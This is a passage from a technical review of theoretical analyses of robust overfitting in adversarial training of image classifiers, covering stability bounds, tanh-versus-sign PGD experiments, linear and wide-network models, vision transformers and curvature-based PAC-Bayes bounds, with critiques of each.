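| 50,000 (one pass) | about 10^15,047 | 25,000 |

A lower learning rate slows the exponential growth but does not stop it. Each update on a shared example multiplies the distance by up to 1 + τ(β + C·q_c(π)). Even a factor of 1.001 compounds to about 10³⁴ over 78,200 updates, the number in 200 epochs with batches of 128 images.

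The proof sets c to the smallest non-zero distance between the two runs at any point in training, so c is not fixed in advance. If more data brings the runs closer together, c may shrink as n grows. For sign steps, the limit 2ε√N/c on the expansiveness then rises, and the training part of the bound need not fall as 1/n.

The bounds are tighter for convex losses, although the losses of neural networks are not convex. For a convex loss, the base falls to 1 + C·q_c(π)/β. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some μ in every direction, and the expansiveness is below μ/(2C), the bound on Δ becomes 4L/(n(μ − 2C·q_c(π))) for any number of updates.

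### Replacing the sign function

The formulas suggest that an attack whose steps change less abruptly with the gradient should lead to a smaller generalisation gap. Tian and Mao tested this by training networks with PGD in which tanh(γg) replaces the sign of each gradient entry g. If an entry changes from 0.001 to −0.001, its sign changes by 2, while tanh(10g) changes by 0.02. At γ = 100,000 the two functions are almost the same. The main experiment trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with ten attack steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

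Lower values of γ gave smaller generalisation gaps on clean images, under the tanh attack, and under PGD with sign steps. At γ = 100,000, but not at γ = 10, test error under the training attack began to rise after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the usual pattern of robust overfitting. Training with the raw gradient kept the gap small throughout. The trend with γ also appeared on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

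However, the networks with small gaps remained vulnerable to PGD with sign steps, even on their training images. The network trained with raw gradients had a small gap under sign steps because it did badly on both training and test images.

Tian and Mao attribute robust overfitting to the poor expansiveness of the sign function, but their theorem cannot establish this, because the generalisation gap can be small even when its upper bound is large. They acknowledge that upper bounds may not adequately explain poor generalisation. The sign function is also the same before and after the learning rate drops at epoch 100, so it cannot by itself explain why test error starts to rise then.

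Another possible explanation for the experimental results is that lowering γ weakens the attack. If a gradient entry g is 0.001, a step with tanh(10g) moves that pixel value by 1% of a sign step, and ten such steps cover about 2.5% of the budget. Training then resembles ordinary training, which is known to have a smaller gap. A weaker attack would also explain the lower error on clean test images at low γ, which Tian and Mao take as a sign that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy may be avoidable.

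A second set of experiments has the same difficulty. Within a small ℓ∞ box, sign steps increase a linear loss the most, and other ℓp norms give other directions. Tian and Mao trained with values of p between 1 and 8, projecting onto the same ℓ∞ box each time. The gap tended to grow with p and exceeded 30 points for nearly all values from 1.3 upwards. They proved that the Lipschitz constant of the direction function is at least 1/(r·N^(1/p)) when gradient entries can be as small as r, and this lower bound also rises with p. But at p = 1 each step changes only the pixel value with the steepest gradient, so ten steps can alter at most 10 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Sign-step PGD was again the strongest attack in the comparison.

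In the bounds of Xing's and Xiao's groups, an error in the training attack adds a term that grows with T, so a weaker attack gives a worse guarantee. But in Tian and Mao's experiments, weaker attacks went with smaller generalisation gaps, even when the loss was measured with sign-step PGD. These experiments don't separate the effect of an attack's strength from that of its expansiveness, because none compares two training attacks that reach equally high losses on the training images but differ in how far their outputs move when the weights change.

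## Analyses that follow the whole training run, 2019 to 2026

Stability bounds limit how far apart two training runs can end, but they don't determine where either run ends or how robust the resulting model is. Finding these requires solving the training dynamics, which nobody can do for a realistic network trained on real photographs. Theorists have therefore studied simpler models, such as linear regression and infinitely wide networks, or artificial images whose useful and useless parts are known.

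Some of these analyses cover only the training data. In 2019, for example, Gao and others proved that adversarial training can bring a very wide network's training loss close to the lowest value available near its starting weights. Guarantees about performance on new data need further assumptions about the distribution the data come from.

### Linear regression with few or many inputs

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, assumed that each input x is a list of d Gaussian numbers and that the target is y = θ·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The model predicts w·x, and the loss is the squared error. An ℓ2 attack can move the prediction by ε‖w‖₂ in either direction, so the adversarial loss is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₂)². If s² is the average squared error without an attack, the average absolute error is √(2/π)·s, and

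average adversarial loss = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖₂·s + ε²‖w‖₂²

The last two terms favour small weights. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, θ has length 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The most robust weights are then about 0.52θ. Compared with θ, they lower the average adversarial loss from 2.05 to 1.76 but raise the ordinary loss from 1 to 1.23. More data cannot remove this increase in ordinary loss, because the formula describes the whole population.

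The formula has a kink at w = 0, where gradient descent can fluctuate instead of settling. Xing's group therefore weakened the attack where the input gradient g is small, multiplying the perturbation by ‖g‖₂/√(‖g‖₂² + ξ²) for a small ξ. They proved that, with this change and a suitable learning rate, gradient descent approaches the lowest possible adversarial loss on new data if d·ln n/√n tends to zero.

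When d grows much faster than n, however, training from zero weights drives the adversarial training loss towards zero, while the adversarial loss on new data approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. This is because n examples reveal at most n of the d directions in which θ could point. The weights that fit them perfectly have a squared length of only about n/d times the variance of y.

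One of the group's simulations used 20 examples with 1,000 inputs each, and targets with a variance of 11. The fitted weights should then have length 0.47, so an attack with ε = 0.1 moves a prediction by about 0.05, while a typical target is about 3.3 from zero. The attack therefore has little effect, and the training curves for ε = 0, 0.01 and 0.1 coincided. The robust generalisation gap in this simulation is almost entirely ordinary overfitting.

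An ℓ1 penalty restores good performance when only k entries of θ are non-zero, the inputs are independent, k·ln d is small compared with n, and the budget is small enough that the most robust weights are not zero. Xing and colleagues also tried the penalty on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, and accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack rose from 50.3% to 54.3%. This result lends little support to the theorem, because the network is far from linear and had more training images than pixel values per image. In the 2020 comparison by Rice and others, an ℓ1 penalty did worse than early stopping.

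### Exact learning curves

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives the whole learning curve for models whose output depends on the input only through w·x. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, and SGD uses each example once. As the dimension grows in proportion to the number of examples, the adversarial loss throughout training approaches a curve that one can compute from a system of differential equations.

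For least squares with a single class centred at zero, adversarial training behaves like ordinary training with a changing learning rate and a changing ℓ2 penalty. Differentiating the formula for the average adversarial loss shows where both come from. Half its gradient is

a·Σ(w − θ) + b·w

a = 1 + √(2/π)·ε‖w‖₂/s, b = ε² + √(2/π)·ε·s/‖w‖₂

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The factor a rescales the ordinary gradient, and the second term pulls the weights towards zero. Both depend on the ratio ‖w‖₂/s, which Sabelli identifies as the quantity that governs the dynamics.

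If this ratio converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a multiple of ‖w‖₂². In the earlier example the multiple is b/a, or about 0.93, so ridge regression multiplies θ by 1/1.93, giving the same 0.52θ. If the learning rate stays above zero, SGD noise also affects s and so changes the penalty.

The attack also makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example's gradient is zero at the correct weights, so SGD with a small constant learning rate can approach them steadily. Under attack, individual examples still have non-zero gradients at the best weights, which keep moving SGD away from them. Sabelli proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimum.

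This model cannot reproduce robust overfitting. Every update uses a fresh example, so there is no gap between performance on training data and performance on new data.

### Large steps in logistic regression

Feng and Paudice studied gradient descent that makes repeated passes over a fixed training set, using all the examples at each step. Their model is logistic regression under an ℓ∞ attack, and they assume that some linear classifier correctly classifies every point in each training example's budget set. For weights w of Euclidean length 1, the robust margin is the smallest value of y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ over the training set.

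They proved that, for any constant learning rate, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest robust margin. An earlier proof by Li and others needed learning rates that were exponentially small in √d. The guaranteed rate of convergence is very slow. After t updates, the distance from the limiting direction is at most of order ln ln t/ln t.

A two-point example shows that this rate is the best possible. The points are (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both labelled +1, with ε = ¼. Ordinary training converges to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which has a robust margin of 0.224, while adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which has a robust margin of 0.25. According to the limiting formula, the adversarially trained direction is about 0.19 away from (1, 0) after a million updates and 0.12 away after a trillion.

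Large learning rates can speed up ordinary logistic regression, because the loss eventually falls steadily after an unstable start. Feng and Paudice showed that this can fail under adversarial attack. For any attack budget and any number of updates T, there is a separable dataset on which the training loss after T updates exceeds its minimum by an amount that depends only on the budget. The loss also rises at infinitely many updates. For any fixed separable dataset, however, the loss tends to zero, roughly as 1/t after t updates.

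These theorems identify the classifier that training converges to but give no error rate on new data. A larger robust margin tightens a margin-based generalisation bound, but whether the resulting classifier is robust depends on the data distribution.

### Infinitely wide networks

A very wide network can be almost linear in its weights during training, because each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) extended this approximation, known as the neural tangent kernel, to adversarial training. They proved that a fully connected network of any fixed depth approaches its linearised version as its layers widen. For the squared loss, they also derived a formula for the linearised network at every moment of training.

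They found that the effect of the attack fades. Training for long enough leaves the network the same as if it had never seen an adversarial example, which they call "AT degeneration" and regard as the main cause of robust overfitting. Their linearised equations give a short explanation. Let r(t) list the network's errors on the unaltered training examples at time t. Its prediction on any input x is then

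prediction at time t = starting prediction − k(x)·(r(0) − r(t))

The coefficients k(x) depend on x, the training inputs and the starting weights, but not on the attack. The attack enlarges some errors more than others, which changes the order in which the network learns its examples. But once every error in r(t) reaches zero, the formula gives the same prediction as ordinary training.

In the linearised model, the final network would be as vulnerable as an ordinary one on both training and test images. Real networks do not degenerate this far. The CIFAR-10 network that Rice and others trained for 200 epochs lost only some of its robustness on test images and kept becoming more robust on training images.

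Two simplifications may account for the difference. First, Fu and Wang replaced the perturbation budget with a learning rate for the attack, so each perturbation grows in proportion to the network's error. Unless that rate rises to compensate, the perturbations shrink to nothing as the network fits its training data. PGD with sign steps still uses the budget however small the loss is. Second, the linearised weight updates use the network's gradients at the unaltered inputs, whereas real adversarial training computes them at the perturbed ones.

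Fu and Wang used their analysis to develop a training method, Adv-NTK, which directly optimises the part of the formula that captures the attack's effect. They report that it makes infinitely wide networks about as robust as finite-width networks.

### Memorising noise to resist attacks

The linearised model leaves out the ability of finite-width networks to change which features they respond to. Li and Li (2025) used this ability in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* to explain why adversarially trained networks often classify new clean images well but fail on attacked ones.

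Each of their images consists of patches, one of which contains the signal, αu for the positive class and −αu for the negative class, where u is a fixed direction of length 1. The other patches contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to u. The network has one trained convolutional layer, whose units raise their positive inputs to a power q of at least 2, and the proof assumes q is odd. The attacker can alter only the signal patch, and only along u, with a budget ε just below α. A robust classifier exists because even the strongest attack cannot change the signal's sign.

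Training nevertheless goes wrong in three phases:

1. The network learns the signal until it classifies clean images correctly.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops. The attack removes nearly all of it, so strengthening it further barely lowers the loss on attacked images.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image, which the attacker cannot alter, and uses it to recognise attacked training images.

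In the second phase, the power q sharply reduces the signal's contribution to the score. If the budget is 99% of α and q = 3, that contribution falls to 0.01³, or a millionth, of its clean value. The network still classifies training images correctly because it has memorised their noise, but this does not help with new images, which contain different noise. Li and Li proved that, as the dimension grows, the clean test error and robust training error both tend to zero, while the robust test error is at least ½ − o(1), where o(1) tends to zero.

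Their simulation used 20 training examples. Accuracy on attacked images was 100% in training but 17.5% in testing, while accuracy on clean test images was 98.5%. But the simulation set the attack budget equal to α, a case the theorem excludes. An attacker with that budget can erase the signal, so no classifier could correctly label more than half of new images under attack. The low test accuracy therefore does not show that training missed a robust solution.

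A second argument is that a network may need far fewer weights to memorise its training images robustly than to be robust on new ones. A network that already classifies clean images well can be made robust on N training images, each with D pixel values, by adding a unit that returns the stored label whenever an input lies in a training image's budget set. This takes roughly ND more weights, or about 150 million for CIFAR-10. Robustness on new images can require a number of weights exponential in D in the worst case, although a worst-case distribution need not resemble photographs.

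Fu and Wang object that this type of analysis does not explain how a network loses robustness it already had. In the theorem, the network never has any robustness on new images, so the theorem explains a large gap at the end of training but not the rise in robust test error after epoch 100.

### When overfitting is harmless

A network can also memorise its training examples and remain robust on new ones, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified vision transformer with one trained attention layer and a fixed linear output. The attention layer sets how much weight each image patch receives.

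Again, one patch carries the signal, and the others contain Gaussian noise. The two classes have signals μ₊ and μ₋, which have equal length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles to each other. The attacker can alter every patch by up to ε, and training uses the exact worst case. The theorem depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

where d is now the number of values in a patch and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Let N be the number of training examples and h the width of the matrices that compute attention. Ignoring constants, there are two cases:

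| Budget | Data needed | What attention does |
|---|---|---|
| At most ‖μ‖/ln h | N·SNR² at least 1 | Learns, as in ordinary training |
| Between ‖μ‖/ln h and ‖μ‖ | N·SNR² at least 1/(target training loss) | Stays nearly uniform, so the model is effectively linear |

In both cases, the robust training loss reaches its target. With probability at least 1 − 1/d, the robust error on new data also satisfies

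robust test error ≤ exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − ε/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant C. If C·d·SNR² is 20, the bound is about two in a billion without an attack and 0.7% when the budget is half the signal's length.

The bound can hold only for ε up to c‖μ‖, with a constant c below 0.71, and not all the way up to ‖μ‖. The two signals are √2·‖μ‖ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.71‖μ‖ can move either one to their midpoint. The two classes then look the same, and every classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

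The required dimensions are also unrealistically large. For 1,000 training examples, a target loss of 0.1 and SNR = 1, the conditions require h to be about 10⁸ and d about 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on artificial data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with the theory, but such experiments cannot meet these conditions.

Memorisation is harmless in this model because the network also learns a signal strong enough to survive the attack. Noise from the training images is nearly at right angles to the noise in a new image, so it contributes little to the new image's score. In Li and Li's model, the memorised noise also contributes little, but the attack leaves almost no signal to outweigh it.

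The outcome depends on more than high dimension. The transformer model and the regression model of Xing's group both have far more dimensions than examples, but in the transformer model every image of a class contains the same signal, so each example reinforces it. In the regression model, each example provides information about a different direction of θ, and most directions remain unknown.

Noisy labels also do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang that fitting noisy data makes linear regression and kernel models more sensitive to their inputs, which raises the adversarial loss. In the patch models the labels are always correct, so the networks memorise irrelevant parts of the images but not wrong labels.

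### A bound for each stage of training

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, approximated the behaviour of an ordinary deep network near its current weights to explain why robust test error falls after a cut in the learning rate and then rises.

SGD with momentum keeps a velocity v alongside the weights. With learning rate τ and momentum m, one update is

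v ← m·v + gradient + mini-batch noise

w ← w − τ·v

The noise is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on all the training data. If the adversarial loss is quadratic near a reference point w̃, its gradient is a linear function of w. The pair (w − w̃, v) then evolves as a linear system with noise, which has an exact solution.

Suppose that the loss's matrix of second derivatives and the noise's covariance matrix commute, which for such matrices means that they share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The system then splits into separate two-variable systems, one for each eigenvector. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ and noise variance γ, the weights eventually fluctuate with variance

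V = τγ / [(1 − m)·λ·(2 − τλ/(1 + m))]

A higher learning rate or more noise spreads the weights out. The system is stable only if the curvature λ is below 2(1 + m)/τ, where m is the momentum and τ is the learning rate. With m = 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01, so training can enter more sharply curved regions after the learning rate is cut.

After a cut, the weights take time to reach their new variance. Xu and Zhang follow this transition by treating the curvature, noise and learning rate as constant over short periods and applying the linear equations repeatedly. The resulting distribution of weights at each stage goes into a PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − η,

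average adversarial loss on new data ≤ L(w̃) + B + ½(λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + …) + R + KL/β + βC²/(8n) + ln(1/η)/β

L(w̃) is the adversarial training loss at the reference point, B accounts for the distance between w̃ and the average weights, and R is the error of the quadratic approximation. C is now the largest possible loss, and β is a constant set to √n. The sum in the middle is the curvature-weighted variance, which measures how much the weights' fluctuations around their mean raise the training loss on average.

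### Curvature and noise on CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, Xu and Zhang trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ten PGD steps and batches of 128 images. The learning rate was 0.1 at first, 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate harmful changes to its weights.

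At each epoch, they used power iteration to find the 20 directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature. They then measured how much the gradients of 128 random batches varied along those directions.

Under adversarial training, curvature and noise stayed low until epoch 100. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold, the noise variances roughly doubled, and robust test error also rose. Under ordinary training, curvature also increased at the middle learning rate, but curvature and noise both fell almost to zero after epoch 150. Weight perturbation suppressed the growth of curvature and noise. The same pattern appeared with a wider network and on other datasets, and curvature was higher with larger perturbation budgets.

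Xu and Zhang argue that adversarial training requires high curvature. To first order, an ℓ2 attack adds ε times the length of the input gradient to the loss. The second derivative of this addition contains a term that is never negative, and they treat the remaining terms as negligible. But the experiments used ℓ∞ attacks, for which the corresponding term counts only pixel values whose gradient is exactly zero and so vanishes for almost all images. The measurements also hold the perturbed images fixed, so they omit curvature that arises because the attack changes with the weights.

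Experiments by Feng and Paudice also suggest that curvature need not keep rising. They kept the learning rate constant and computed each update from the whole training set. In ordinary training, the largest curvature rose to about 2/τ, the stability limit without momentum, and stayed near it. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and declined to well below that limit. They saw this with several architectures, datasets and attacks. The later rise in Xu and Zhang's runs may therefore depend on cutting the learning rate or on mini-batch noise, rather than on adversarial training alone.

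### Does the variance term explain robust overfitting?

According to Xu and Zhang, the cut at epoch 100 first shrinks the curvature-weighted variance, which lowers the robust test error. Rising curvature and noise then increase the variance again, and the test error follows. The formula for V makes it possible to check how much each of them contributes. Multiplying it by λ gives

λV = τγ / [(1 − m)·(2 − τλ/(1 + m))]

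The λ in front has cancelled. Curvature now matters only through the last bracket, and its effect is small unless λ is close to the stability limit. The table shows what a fourfold rise in curvature does to λV at a constant learning rate:

| Curvature as a share of the limit | Growth from curvature alone | Growth if noise also doubles |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% → 4% | 1.03 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% → 40% | 1.5 times | 3 times |
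| 20% → 80% | 4 times | 8 times |

Far from the limit, nearly all the growth comes from the doubling of the noise, and the fourfold rise in curvature contributes almost nothing.

The variance term may rise with test error within the middle stage, but it does not follow test error across the whole run. Once the weights settle after the second cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150, the formula gives a λV of at most a fifth of its value after the first cut, even with four times the curvature and twice the noise. Xu and Zhang's own estimates also drop sharply after the second cut. Yet robust test accuracy was worse in the final stage than soon after epoch 100.

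Batch size gives another conflicting result. Larger batches reduce the noise and therefore the variance term, but they worsened robust performance late in training in Xu and Zhang's experiments. Xu and Zhang attribute this to the KL term, which grows as the weights become more concentrated. Their account of the main experiment relies on the variance term outweighing the KL term, so their explanation changes between experiments.

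The theorem's variance term also presents a problem, because it comes from expanding the average *training* loss, which is only one of the two losses compared in the generalisation gap. In robust overfitting the training loss keeps falling, so any increase in this term must be smaller than the decrease in the others. Only the KL term and the constants in the bound limit the gap. High curvature might still go with poor generalisation, but the theorem does not show that it causes the gap.

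### Testing the assumptions

The bound assumes that the weights at each stage are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with the randomness coming from the training algorithm. A single training run gives only one draw per epoch, so the curvature measurements cannot test this assumption. Xu and Zhang extend the theorem to mixtures of Gaussians, which would allow different runs to settle in different regions.

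The quadratic approximation is reasonable only while the weights stay close to the reference point. The formula for V also requires positive curvature in every direction, since a direction of negative curvature has no stable variance. When some of the leading directions had negative curvature in the experiments, Xu and Zhang left them out of the formula. They also omitted the approximation error R from their estimates.

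They tested the commuting assumption directly by measuring how much of the noise covariance lay off the diagonal in the basis of the 20 curvature directions. The assumption held well for adversarial training and weight perturbation, but less well late in ordinary training. The test covers only the noise within those 20 directions, and the network has about 11 million weights.

Measuring only 20 directions matters most for the KL term. Xu and Zhang prove that the top 20 directions can represent changes in the term's logarithmic part if the variances in all other directions stay nearly constant. Cutting the learning rate violates this condition, because the formula for V predicts that the variance will fall roughly tenfold in every direction far from the stability limit. A tenfold fall in 20 directions adds about 0.1 to the bound, but the same fall in all 11 million directions would add about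 57,000. The fall in the variance term could not offset this increase, so the full bound would get much worse at epoch 100, when robust test error improves most.

Flat directions contract slowly, so the actual increase soon after the cut would be smaller. Xu and Zhang present their 20-direction estimates as indicators of trends, not as calibrated values of the full bound. But the trend in 20 directions may differ from the trend in the whole sum, and their argument that the fall in variance outweighs the rise in the KL term depends on the two trends matching.
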